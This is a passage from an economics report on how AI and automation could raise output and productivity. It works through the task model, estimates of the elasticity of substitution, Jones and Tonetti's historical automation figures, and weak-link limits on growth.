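Most industry-level evidence suggests that industries are complements. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61%, whereas the linear formula gives 0.23%, because oil's share of spending rose as it became scarce. They also estimate that changing shares reduced cumulative US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points, as slowly improving industries came to account for more of total sales. But firms within an industry are usually substitutes, so a breakthrough at one firm can raise output by more than the linear formula implies. The same breakthrough across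 the whole industry raises output by less than the single-firm case would suggest.

### An activity that becomes ten times as productive

Baqaee and Farhi also give a formula that works for gains of any size, provided that labour is the only scarce input, workers can move freely and σ is the same throughout the economy. For an activity that starts with a 5% share while everything else stays the same, it becomes:

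output = [0.95 + 0.05 × A^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

With σ = 2 and A = 10, output is 0.95 + 0.5, or 1.45 times its starting level. With σ = 0.5, output is (0.95 + 0.05/√10)^(−2), or 1.072 times its starting level. As σ approaches one, output approaches 10^0.05, or 1.122 times its starting level.

| Productivity of the activity | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | +0.47% | +0.48% | +0.50% |
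| Twice as high | +3.0% | +3.5% | +5.0% |
| Ten times as high | +7.2% | +12.2% | +45% |

The value of σ barely matters in the first row, but in the last row it changes the gain in total output more than sixfold. A tenfold gain in productivity cuts the product's relative price to a tenth of what it was. With σ = 0.5, people respond by buying about three times as much of it relative to other things, most of its workers leave for other activities, and its share falls from 5% to 1.6%. Even infinite productivity would then raise total output by only 11%. With σ = 2, people buy a hundred times as much relative to other things, workers move in, and the share rises to 34%.

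Baqaee and Farhi's second term moves the linear formula's estimate in the right direction, but by the wrong amount for a gain this large. The corrected estimate is 5.4% where the exact answer is 7.2%, and 27% where the exact answer is 45%.

These figures depend on workers changing jobs. If they all had to stay where they were, the tenfold gain would raise output by 4.7% with σ = 0.5 and by 23% with σ = 2. In the first case, too many workers would be making a product people already had enough of, and in the second, too few would be working in the activity that had become very productive. The full gain therefore takes at least as long as workers take to change jobs. With σ = 1, nobody needs to change jobs, and output rises by 12.2% whether or not workers can move.

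Hulten's theorem still holds at each point during a large productivity gain. A statistician looking back can add up the small gains, using the actual share for each year, and get the right total. But someone forecasting a tenfold gain doesn't know the later shares and has to assume a value for σ to predict them.

### Models built around a balanced growth path

A similar problem affects many of the models that economists use to study recessions, inflation and interest rates. The modeller works out a balanced growth path, measures every variable as a percentage deviation from it, and replaces the true, curved equations with straight lines that match them at the path. This method, called log-linearisation, makes a large model much easier to solve.

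In the cube-root economy from the first section, capital per worker settles at 8 units. If it starts 10% below that level, it grows by 0.44% in the first year according to the exact equation and by 0.42% according to the log-linear approximation. If it starts at 1 unit, the exact equation gives 18% and the approximation gives 8.3%. In an ordinary recession, an economy stays close enough to its long-run path that the error is typically about as small as in the first case. Very rapid automation could move the economy much further from that path, which would make the error larger.

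Automation could also change the economy's long-run growth path. In the same economy, with technology improving by 2% a year, the capital stock is three times annual output. If technology improved by 10% a year, saving would not raise capital as fast as output at that ratio, and capital would settle at only 1.5 times output. The annual return on capital before depreciation would double from 11% to 22%. A model log-linearised around the old path would wrongly predict a return to the old ratio. The modeller can log-linearise again around the new path, if there is one. If growth keeps accelerating, there is no such path, and the modeller has to solve the original equations year by year.

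### Errors in the inputs and effects left out

Approximation explains little of the disagreement about AI so far. The next table applies the exact formula to the three sets of inputs, treating the labour in the affected tasks as a single activity and the experimental results as gains in output per worker.

| Source of inputs | Labour in affected tasks, as a share of GDP | Gain in productivity | TFP gain, σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
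|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.6% | 27% | 0.59% | 0.63% | 0.70% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 17.1% | 40% | 5.5% | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 11.3% | 175% | 9.7% | 12.2% | 19.9% |

Multiplying a share by a percentage gain in productivity is exact only when σ = 2, so the last column matches the simple products. With Acemoglu's inputs, the value of σ changes the result by about a tenth of a percentage point over a decade, while switching to Aghion and Bunel's inputs changes it by five or six points. With a gain of 175%, the choice of σ starts to matter as much as the choice between sets of inputs, and it would matter even more with the fivefold speed-up in Anthropic's data.

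Even good experiments leave the inputs uncertain, because speeding up a task does not always make the whole job more productive. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Danish administrative data showing that adopting chatbots had only small effects on workers' earnings and hours. In the experiment with professionals, the best AI models working alone earned grades of about 6 out of 7, but people using those models earned about 4.3, no better than people using weaker models. The gain might be much larger than the experiment measured if firms let the models do such tasks alone, or smaller if checking the results takes hours that nobody recorded.

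Acemoglu's formula omits some effects of AI, whatever inputs are used. Aghion and Bunel leave out the use of AI to produce new ideas, which could speed up research and raise growth permanently, so they accept that their estimate may be too low. Weak competition among AI suppliers could make it too high. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as an example of an invention that speeds up growth only while people are adopting it. Acemoglu's formula treats AI as this kind of invention. It also can't account for firms reorganising around a new technology, which Anthropic's economists regard as the source of the largest gains from electricity and computing.

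New products are the clearest omission. Hulten's theorem weights each activity by its current sales, so a product that does not yet exist gets a weight of zero, however valuable it turns out to be. Acemoglu discusses new tasks separately and warns that some, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, could add to GDP while making people worse off. Economists who include new tasks in a growth model have to specify how the tasks arise and whether people or machines will do them.

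## How work moves from people to machines

The task model divides production into tasks, such as welding a car door or checking an invoice, whose results combine into total output. People do each task at first, and machines can do it once a suitable machine exists. Automation means deciding to switch a task from labour to capital, which differs from buying more machines for tasks that machines already do.

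*Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) traces the idea to a 1961 paper by David Champernowne. Zeira built it into a model of long-run growth in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo extended it in 2018 by letting new tasks appear.

### Choosing between a worker and a machine

Firms give each task to whichever costs less. Let w be the hourly wage and r the hourly rental price of a machine. If a worker completes h units of the task in an hour and a machine completes m, the firm uses the machine when:

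r/m ≤ w/h

The models treat people and machines as perfect substitutes within a task. *Automation*, a research review by Restrepo (2023), gives the example of a robot that welds car parts as well as a person would. Restrepo accepts that this is a simplification, since many machines need people to tend them and some customers prefer to deal with a person. Substitution between tasks is harder. A car needs both welding and painting, and extra welding doesn't make up for missing paint. The elasticity of substitution σ here measures how easily one task can replace another.

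Suppose a parcel company has to unload, sort and deliver every parcel. Its workers earn $24 an hour, and the rental price of a machine falls from $30 an hour to $15.

| Task | Parcels per worker-hour | Cost by hand | Parcels per machine-hour | Cost by machine at $30 | Cost by machine at $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unloading | 12 | $2.00 | 60 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Sorting | 24 | $1.00 | 20 | $1.50 | $0.75 |
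| Delivery | 12 | $2.00 | 5 | $6.00 | $3.00 |

At $30, the company uses machines only for unloading, and each parcel costs $3.50 in total. At $15, sorting by machine becomes cheaper than sorting by hand, so the company switches. People still make the deliveries, and a parcel now costs $3.00.

The decision depends on wages as well as the price of machines. With machines at $15 an hour, the sorting machine is worth using only if wages are above $18. In a country where workers earn $12, sorting by hand costs 50 cents, so the company would keep its sorters. Zeira (1998) uses this logic to explain part of the gap between rich and poor countries, because firms adopt labour-saving machines only where productivity is already high, and the machines then widen the difference. *Machines as Engines of Growth* (Zeira 2006) describes a feedback loop in which high wages encourage firms to use machines,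 which raises wages further. The loop starts only if the economy is productive enough, and monopoly power can prevent it by holding wages down.

### Displacement and productivity effects

Automation affects the demand for labour in two opposite ways. Before the parcel company automated sorting, each parcel took 7.5 minutes of human work (2.5 for sorting and 5 for delivery). Afterwards, it took only the 5 minutes for delivery. If the number of parcels stayed the same, the company would need a third fewer hours of work, a loss called the displacement effect.

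Each parcel also costs the company 14% less. If the company passes the saving on, customers send more parcels, and each extra parcel needs someone to deliver it. Customers may also spend some of what they save on other things that people help to produce. This extra demand for labour is the productivity effect. The company would have to handle 50% more parcels to keep all its workers, which is a lot to expect from a 14% price cut, so some sorters would probably have to find work elsewhere.

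The displacement effect is the same whether the machine saves a little money or a lot. If machines cost $19 an hour, sorting a parcel by machine would cost 95 cents. The company would save only 5 cents per parcel but cut the same 2.5 minutes of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so" because they are good enough to replace people but not much cheaper.

Most of the firm-level studies Restrepo reviews find that firms adopting automation pay a smaller share of their income to workers, like the parcel company, where labour falls from 86% of costs to 67%. The same firms often hire more people than their competitors. But a firm that cuts its costs can take business and jobs from its rivals, so this hiring doesn't show that automation creates jobs overall. Restrepo also shows that labour's share falls at the adopting firm whether tasks are complements or substitutes, although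 the effect on the whole economy is harder to determine.

### New tasks

New tasks can offset displacement, because people often do them before machines do. Zeira's 1998 model had no new tasks. In that model, labour's share of income falls towards zero and TFP never grows, so all growth comes from adding capital. Nakamura and Zeira point out that both results conflict with the data, and they correct them by letting new tasks appear continually.

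In their version, firms take up every new task only if σ is above one, because more variety raises output only when tasks are substitutes. When tasks are complements, an extra task is another step that must be done before anything is finished. If the parcel company had to add a customs check costing $1 per parcel, it would hire more people, but each parcel would cost more. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid this problem by having each new task replace an old one, and they assume that people are more productive at the new tasks.

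Nakamura and Zeira also find that unemployment caused by automation fades over time. In their model, wages are high enough for firms to adopt every new machine only if new tasks for people appear faster than machines take over old ones. They also assume that labour's share of income never falls to zero, so people's continued work is partly an assumption of the model.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much automation contributed to past US growth, using a model in which σ is well below one. The model keeps the list of tasks fixed and treats new kinds of work as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Fixing the list makes the model much simpler, but it leaves out most of the value of entirely new products.

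### More labour and less capital per task

When tasks are complements, automation has much the same effect as increasing labour and reducing capital. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, ten workers and ten machines. The workers do five tasks and the machines do five, so each task has two workers or two machines. If machines take over a sixth task, the workers concentrate on the remaining four, with 2.5 workers on each, while the machines spread over six, with about 1.67 machines on each.

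If a worker and a machine are equally productive and σ is 0.5, this switch lowers output by 4%, because there are too few machines for the tasks they now do. With 20 machines, the same switch would raise output by 10%. Automation therefore raises output only when machines are plentiful or productive enough to cover more tasks.

To measure this in real data, Jones and Tonetti use the constant-elasticity formula from the first section, which they show follows from the task model. Their version has a multiplier on capital as well as on labour. B_L multiplies labour, like B in the Solow model, and B_K multiplies capital. Automation raises B_L and lowers B_K, while improving the machines that do already automated tasks raises B_K.

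In US private business between 1950 and 2023, B_L grew by 2.3% a year and B_K fell by 1.0% a year. Weighted by income shares of 0.65 and 0.35, these rates give TFP growth of about 1.2% a year. Young (2025) had already found that the multiplier on capital was falling. In the task model, B_K can fall even while machines improve a great deal, because firms spread them over more tasks. In a model without tasks, the fall would seem to mean that machines became less productive for seventy years, which is hard to believe. B_K also fell in retail and software, but it rose in agriculture and computer manufacturing.

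This makes it easier to reconcile automation with balanced growth, which requires progress that has the same effect as adding labour. Automation raises B_L even though it replaces people with machines.

### Why switching adds no productivity by itself

If the rental price of machines falls gradually, the parcel company switches to machines when the price reaches $20 an hour. At that price, sorting a parcel costs $1 by hand or by machine, so switching saves nothing. The company saves money only as the rental price falls further. At $15 an hour, sorting a parcel by machine costs 75 cents, and each parcel costs $3.00 in total, compared with $3.25 if the company still sorted by hand.

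Jones and Tonetti prove that the same holds for the whole economy, as long as wages, machine prices and productivity change smoothly. Firms then automate each task when the two costs are equal, and the switch adds nothing to TFP. All TFP growth comes from three sources:

TFP growth = (capital share × growth of machine productivity) + (labour share × growth of human productivity) + other TFP growth

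Machine productivity is how much a machine gets done at a given task, and human productivity is the same for a person. Their growth rates are averages over the tasks that each performs. Other TFP growth includes better quality and the better use of resources. Because the two shares add up to one, the equation simplifies to:

TFP growth = baseline + (capital share × gap)

The baseline is human productivity growth plus other TFP growth, and the gap is how much faster machine productivity grows than human productivity. Automation matters because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

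Switching from workers to machines can raise TFP if the new machine is much cheaper from the start. Restrepo models automation this way: a task goes from impossible to automate to clearly worth automating in one step. If a company paid workers $1 to sort each parcel and someone invented a machine that did it for 40 cents, the company would save 60 cents per parcel from the day it switched.

How much growth economists attribute to automation depends on whether they count the machines' later improvements. A smooth switch from people to machines contributes nothing at the moment it happens, but it contributes a lot if those improvements are included. Jones and Tonetti compare this to measuring how much new firms contribute to growth. Apple and Google added little in their first year, but a great deal if everything they did later counts too.

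### Measuring automation's contribution since 1950

Official statistics give TFP growth and the capital share, but nobody records how productive people and machines are at each task. Jones and Tonetti work this out from the growth of B_L, which has three causes: people get better at their tasks, other TFP rises, and automation concentrates labour on fewer tasks. Subtracting the effect of automation leaves the baseline:

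baseline ≤ growth of B_L − x/(1 − σ)

Here x is the automation rate, the percentage of tasks still done by people that firms automate each year. With σ at 0.3 and an automation rate of 1.7%, the baseline for private business is at most 2.3 − 1.7/0.7, or about −0.1% a year. TFP grew by 1.2%, so machines must account for about 1.3 points. Dividing this by the capital share of 0.35 gives a gap of at least 3.6 points a year (calculated from unrounded figures).

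These results are limits because Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. They base this assumption on Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. If this observation is right, machines tend to take over tasks on which people spend a lot of time.

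Jones and Tonetti estimated the automation rate using Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches for information and writes reports. For each industry, it listed tasks that production requires and a person could in principle do (150 per industry, according to their January 2026 slides). It then estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the answers. For private business, the automated share was about a third in 1950. If 1.7% of the remaining tasks were automated each year, the share would reach about 80% by 2023.

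Finally, they calculated how much slower TFP would have grown if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 (or 1987 for industries whose data start then) while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did.

| Industry | TFP growth per year | Automation rate | Baseline, at most | Gap, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
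| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7% | 2.4% | −0.5% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail, from 1987 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The baseline can be near zero even if education and machines have made people more productive since 1950, because the official TFP figures already leave out the effects of better education, and the baseline also leaves out the machines people work with. Jones and Tonetti think a college graduate today would probably not be much better than a 1950 graduate at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer.

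Stopping automation causes such a large loss because, when tasks are complements, a fixed set of automated tasks accounts for a shrinking share of costs as machines improve. Without further automation, capital would have earned almost none of private business income by 2023, compared with the actual 42%, so further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing. TFP rose to about 2.4 times its 1950 level. With 87% of the growth missing, it would have risen by only about 12%.

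The loss is smaller in the individual industries mainly because most of their data start in 1987, so it has less time to build up. The data for agriculture start in 1950, but its loss is only 28%, partly because capital earns a very large share of the industry's income and so takes longer to lose importance.

The 87% figure assumes that machines and people would have improved just as fast without further automation, so it is not a forecast of what would have happened in that case. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that researchers would probably have worked on different things. For instance, engineers who couldn't automate new tasks might have designed better tools for workers, which would have made the loss smaller.

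### How reliable the estimates are

The results for private business change a great deal with the automation rate and with σ.

| σ | Automation rate | Baseline, at most | Gap, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | As measured | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| 0.3 | As measured | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| 0.5 | As measured | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| 0.3 | Half as high | 1.1% | 0.1 points | not reported |

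The automation rate is the weakest part of the calculation, and Jones and Tonetti call its measurement "heroic". With σ at 0.3, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the rate changes the gap by about 0.4 points. If the true rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline could account for almost all TFP growth. Stopping automation in 1950 could then have reduced TFP growth by as little as about 3%.

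ChatGPT could easily be wrong by that much. Its answer depends on how it divides work into tasks. If it splits unloading into five tasks but counts delivery as one, the parcel company looks more automated. It also has to estimate how firms worked in the 1950s from the available records. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to produce margins of error, which would show how consistent ChatGPT's answers are, but not whether they are correct.

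The gap could still be large if the automation rate is lower, because 0.1 points is only a minimum. If newly automated tasks had used twice as much labour as the average task people still did, half the automation rate would give the original gap of 3.6 points. Newly automated tasks could also have used less labour than average. At the parcel company, sorting took 2.5 minutes per parcel, while the two tasks people still did took 3.75 minutes on average. If the same two-thirds ratio held across the economy, the measured automation rate would give a gap of about 1.3 points. Better estimates would need data on how many hours people spent on each task before firms automated it.

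The results also depend on σ, because a higher σ means that automation accounts for more of the growth in B_L and the baseline for less. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly because a review of many studies found an average elasticity of about 0.3 between capital and labour. Several recent studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks, σ, should be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour. When wages rise, firms can use less of the tasks that people do, and they can also give some of those tasks to machines. The elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, but σ includes only the first. If 0.3 is right for capital and labour, σ should be below 0.3, which would make the gap smaller.

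The results for σ = 0.5 are hard to believe. The baseline would have fallen by 0.9% a year, so human productivity and other TFP combined would have dropped by almost half since 1950. A loss of 134% also means that TFP would have fallen if firms had stopped automating new tasks. Either σ is lower than 0.5 or the automation rate is lower than ChatGPT estimated.

These were nevertheless the main results in the January slides, which used σ = 0.5. A draft by Jones and Tonetti from later that month gave a gap of at least 5 points. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026) summarised their February talk as attributing around half of past growth to automation. The figures of 3.6 points and 87% are from the March version. They differ from January's almost entirely because σ is lower, since the March version reproduces the January results when σ is 0.5. The lower value is more plausible, but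 it makes the conclusion more sensitive to the automation rate. In the January slides, halving that rate still left a gap of 1.2 points and a loss of 45%.

*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor's July blog post about the paper, gave σ as 0.2. Judging by the March results for 0.1 and 0.3, this would put the gap at roughly 2.8 points and the loss at about 70%. If ChatGPT's automation rate is about right, machines improved considerably faster than people for any of these values of σ. The evidence for the exact size of the gap, or for the 87%, is much weaker.

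### What much faster growth would require

Under the March estimates, machines would have to improve much faster for TFP to grow 10% a year. Capital earned 42% of private business income in 2023, so the gap would have to be about 24 percentage points a year, up from an estimated 3.6 points in the past. Even in the computer industry, the estimated gap was 9.5 points. Firms would also have to automate new tasks much faster, or capital's share of income would shrink and improvements in machines would add less to TFP growth.

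Faster automation would not produce very high productivity growth unless machines also improved faster. If capital earned all income but the gap stayed at 3.6 points, TFP would grow by only about 3.5% a year. Output could grow faster than TFP, because machines could also produce more machines.

The historical automation rate of about 2% a year may be a poor guide to whether any of this will happen. It reflects machines that engineers mostly designed for one task at a time, and Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI. Bayesian Investor argues that AI broke that pattern when systems began to apply what they had learned from one task to others, and expects robots to match people at general physical work by around 2030. A machine that can learn many tasks could take them over much faster, but the historical data cannot show by how much.

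## How the tasks left to people limit total output

Suppose machines become extremely good at most tasks, but a few tasks still need people. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one, total output depends mainly on how much of the remaining work people can do. Economists call a task a weak link when doing more of the other tasks cannot make up for a shortage of it. Those who expect AI to raise growth only slowly base much of their case on weak links, while their critics doubt that the remaining tasks will stay scarce for long.

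### The O-ring theory and Baumol's cost disease

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had gone brittle in record cold and leaked. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In Kremer's model, a product needs many steps, and the chances of getting each step right multiply together. A firm that gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time makes a working product 90% of the time. If one of those steps succeeds only half the time, 46% of the products work, and perfecting the other nine raises that to just 50%.

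Kremer's limit exists because no step can succeed more than 100% of the time. Automation models use quantities, which have no such ceiling, so their limit comes from setting σ below one. Jones and Tonetti give the extreme case, in which every task but one has infinite output and total output equals the output of the remaining task.

William Baumol described in 1967 how a limit like this can tighten gradually. When an industry's productivity grows quickly, as in farming, its products become cheap and its share of total spending falls. Slow-growing industries come to dominate the economy, and overall growth falls towards their rate, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago, but the players' pay has had to rise to keep them from taking other jobs.

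The table below shows the effect in an economy with two industries, each of which starts with half of all spending. Productivity rises by 10% a year in one industry and stays constant in the other. Labour is the only input and moves freely between them, and σ is 0.5.

| Year | Productivity of the fast industry | Its share of spending | Growth of total output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
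| 0 | 1 | 50% | 4.8% | 1 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 23% | 2.2% | 2.4 |
| 50 | 117 | 8% | 0.8% | 3.4 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 3.9 |

Total output never reaches four times its starting level, even though productivity in half of the original economy keeps growing at 10%. With σ = 2, the fast industry would come to make up almost all of the economy, and output growth would rise towards 10%.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) combines Baumol's idea with the task model. It argues that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", which in the model means the tasks people still do. Automated goods lose share of GDP as they get cheaper and regain it as firms automate more tasks. If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, these two effects balance in the long run, and the economy grows at a steady rate even though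 people do fewer and fewer tasks. With 1.7% of the remaining tasks automated each year and σ at 0.3, that rate is about 2.4%.

Weak links therefore don't stop growth as long as firms keep automating them, but growth slows when firms run out of tasks they can automate. In a case Jones and Tonetti consider, machines can never do 5% of tasks, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Benzell, an economist who reviewed the 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* for The Unjournal, explains the asymmetry between capital and labor with a joke he once heard, that an economy can always have more capital per person but can't have more people per person.

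### The gain from infinite productivity

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much richer an economy would become if some of its tasks became infinitely productive. The constant-elasticity formula raises each task's output to the power ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and adds the results. Under competition, each group of tasks has the same share of this sum as it has of income. If the affected tasks make up a share s of total costs before the change, they contribute s·Y^ρ to the sum and all other tasks contribute (1 − s)·Y^ρ.

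When σ is below one, ρ is negative, and an infinite quantity raised to a negative power is zero. The affected tasks drop out of the sum, which leaves:

(new output)^ρ = (1 − s) × (old output)^ρ

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is one, and the formula gives the same result as when one person does the steps of a job one after another. If a step that takes a third of the time becomes instant, that person finishes 1.5 times as many jobs in the same total time.

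Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by 0.9% if σ is 0.3 and by 2% if σ is 0.5. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes the same point with computing power. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute.

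The more important case is cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Labour earns about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that goes to cognitive work, so s is one third. If σ is 0.3, the gain is 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or 19% (the paper gives 18%). According to Conversable Economist, the journal version of Jones's essay also gives 19%, but with cognitive work making up half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% for that share if σ is 0.2.

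When σ is as low as 0.3, a large finite increase in the output of cognitive tasks raises total output almost as much as an infinite one. Doubling the output of these tasks raises total output by 14%, and multiplying it by ten raises total output by 18.9%, compared with 19% in the infinite case.

### What the formula holds fixed

The formula assumes that the output of every other task stays the same. In the cognitive case, this means that half the workforce loses its work and nobody moves to other tasks. The capital stock doesn't grow either, even though a richer economy could save more.

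The next table relaxes these assumptions, with s = 1/3 and σ = 0.3. The formula behind the first row is Jones and Tonetti's. The other rows are this report's calculations using their production function.

| What adjusts after cognitive work becomes unlimited | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% |
| Capital grows in step with output | 35% |
| Displaced workers move to the other tasks that people do | 48% |
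| Both | 169% |

In the 48% case, twice as many people work on the remaining labour tasks, so the output of those tasks doubles. Machines still do a third of the original economy's work, and their number has not changed. Output therefore rises to (1/3 × 2^(−0.7/0.3) + 1/3)^(−0.3/0.7), or 1.48, times its original level. The machines' tasks now limit output most, which is why adding capital makes such a large difference. If people keep saving the same fraction of their income, the capital stock eventually rises in proportion to output, and output reaches 2.7 times its original level.

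Spread over 30 years, a gain of 19% adds about 0.6% a year to growth, while a gain of 169% adds about 3.4%. The larger figure is probably too high, because it assumes that displaced accountants become as good at nursing or electrical work as the people already doing those jobs. But the 19% assumes that nobody finds new work, so it isn't a forecast for several decades either. Jones and Tonetti present the 19% calculation as a warm-up exercise, and their full model, which they use for projections, lets workers move and capital accumulate.

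Adjustment matters even more as automation spreads. The table below again uses σ = 0.3 and shows output relative to its starting level.

| Share of people's current work that machines take over and do without limit | Output if nothing adjusts | Output once workers move and capital grows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 1.5 times | 27 times |
| 95% | 1.5 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 1.6 times | 720 times |

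The last column equals (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ)), where f is the share in the first column. Jones and Tonetti derive the same multiplier for the effect of concentrating labour on fewer tasks. Each time the work left to people halves, output is multiplied by 2.7. Jones concludes that growth can accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. The table supports the view that the largest gains come late, but the earlier gains are not small if people can move to the remaining tasks. The bottom row is a limit, not a plausible economy, because it requires the whole workforce to move into work that now occupies 1% of it.

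The software example also leaves out tasks that software could take over, because the 2% covers only tasks that software already does. If AI made programming nearly free, firms could write software for tasks that people do today, and those tasks would move from labour to capital. The 2% figure therefore shows only how little there is to gain from improving existing software.

### Estimates of σ

Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 rests on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which sets an upper limit on σ. The lowest estimate comes from a 2022 review by Sebastian Gechert and three co-authors. The estimates they collected average about 0.9, but the average falls to 0.3 after they correct for publication bias (researchers tend to leave out results that look implausible) and for weaker methods. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) found 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing by building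 up from individual plants, so their figure includes business shifting between plants. Alwyn Young (2025) found 0.4 to 0.5 using data on US industries.

These studies all put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one, but the possible gains still range widely.

| σ | Unlimited software (s = 2%) | Unlimited cognitive work (s = 1/3), nothing adjusts | Unlimited cognitive work, displaced workers move |
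|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 31% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4.8% | 158% | 255% |

If the lowest estimate is right, only the top rows apply. Under the highest estimate, σ could be 0.5 or more, and unlimited cognitive work would raise output by at least half even if nobody changed jobs. In slides from May 2026, Jones states as a general rule that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP, but this holds only when σ is 0.5 and the share is small.

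Income trends give some further evidence that σ is below one. Jones and Tonetti note that computers' share of income is smaller than it was around 2000, even though computers are everywhere. The rise in capital's overall share is weak evidence against a low σ. The two seem to conflict because capital has become more abundant, and an abundant input should lose share when tasks are complements. But reviewers for The Unjournal give two explanations, either of which would remove the conflict. Trammell observes that automation can raise capital's share even when capital and labour are complements, because machines take over more tasks. Benzell thinks the part of income that has risen is mostly profit, which statisticians count as capital income although it isn't a return on machines.

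### Estimates from small changes and forecasts of large ones

All these estimates come from modest differences in wages and machine prices. The constant-elasticity formula assumes that σ would be the same if the price of cognitive work fell almost to zero. Nobody has observed such a fall, and data from smaller changes can't test the assumption.

*Comment on Barnett 2025* raises this objection to a calculation that reached a much larger number. Barnett had GPT-4o, an AI model, sort tasks by whether people could do them remotely, and it classed about 34% as remote. He then calculated how much output would rise if the remote workforce grew a thousandfold. Using the pandemic's shift to remote work as a guide, he took 10 as an optimistic elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person tasks, which multiplies output by 300. A pessimistic value of 0.5 multiplies it by only 1.5 to 3. The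 comment objects that a function fitted to past variation is not suited to a shock of that size. The pandemic is also a poor guide because it showed that many people could do the same job from home, while Barnett's calculation depends on whether extra remote work can replace work that nobody can do from home.

The same objection applies to a σ of 0.3, which could be too high or too low. Firms might use up the easy substitutions first, which would make σ fall as the change grew larger. Given decades and a strong incentive, they might also invent substitutes that don't exist today, which would raise it. In Baumol's own example of live music, nobody found a way for a quartet to play faster, but recordings and broadcasts replaced live musicians on most of the occasions that once required them.

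Some recent theory does not assume a fixed elasticity of substitution between people and AI. In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a firm has to pay to train or adapt a model for a task before using it. AI is worth using for a task only if the firm does enough of that task to spread the cost. How easily AI replaces labour therefore depends on the scale of production, so an estimate of the elasticity from one period may not hold once firms use AI more widely.

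*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) explains that Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck does not assume any value of σ. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task also grows without limit, or when one more unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. This definition covers more than weak links. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ is one, every task is a bottleneck because its value keeps rising, but output can still grow without limit. An essential task therefore caps output only if other tasks substitute for it poorly even when they are almost free.

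### The critics' case and the replies

Many critics accept the mathematics but dispute whether the model describes AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that a growth economist would have recognized the building blocks of Jones and Tonetti's model ten years ago. Coey would add digital workers as a third input, alongside people and ordinary machines. Investment could increase the number of digital workers quickly, whereas the human workforce grows slowly regardless of wages.

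The model already covers digital workers, because it counts anything other than a person that does a task as capital. If digital workers can do only cognitive tasks, output stays finite even with an unlimited number of them, as in the cognitive case above. The limit disappears only if digital workers and robots together can do everything people do. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) notes that models in which AI is a perfect substitute for labour need an elasticity far above existing estimates. This is a good reason not to treat AI as extra people in every part of today's economy, but it is a weaker argument about the future, because the estimates come from machines that could each do only a few tasks.

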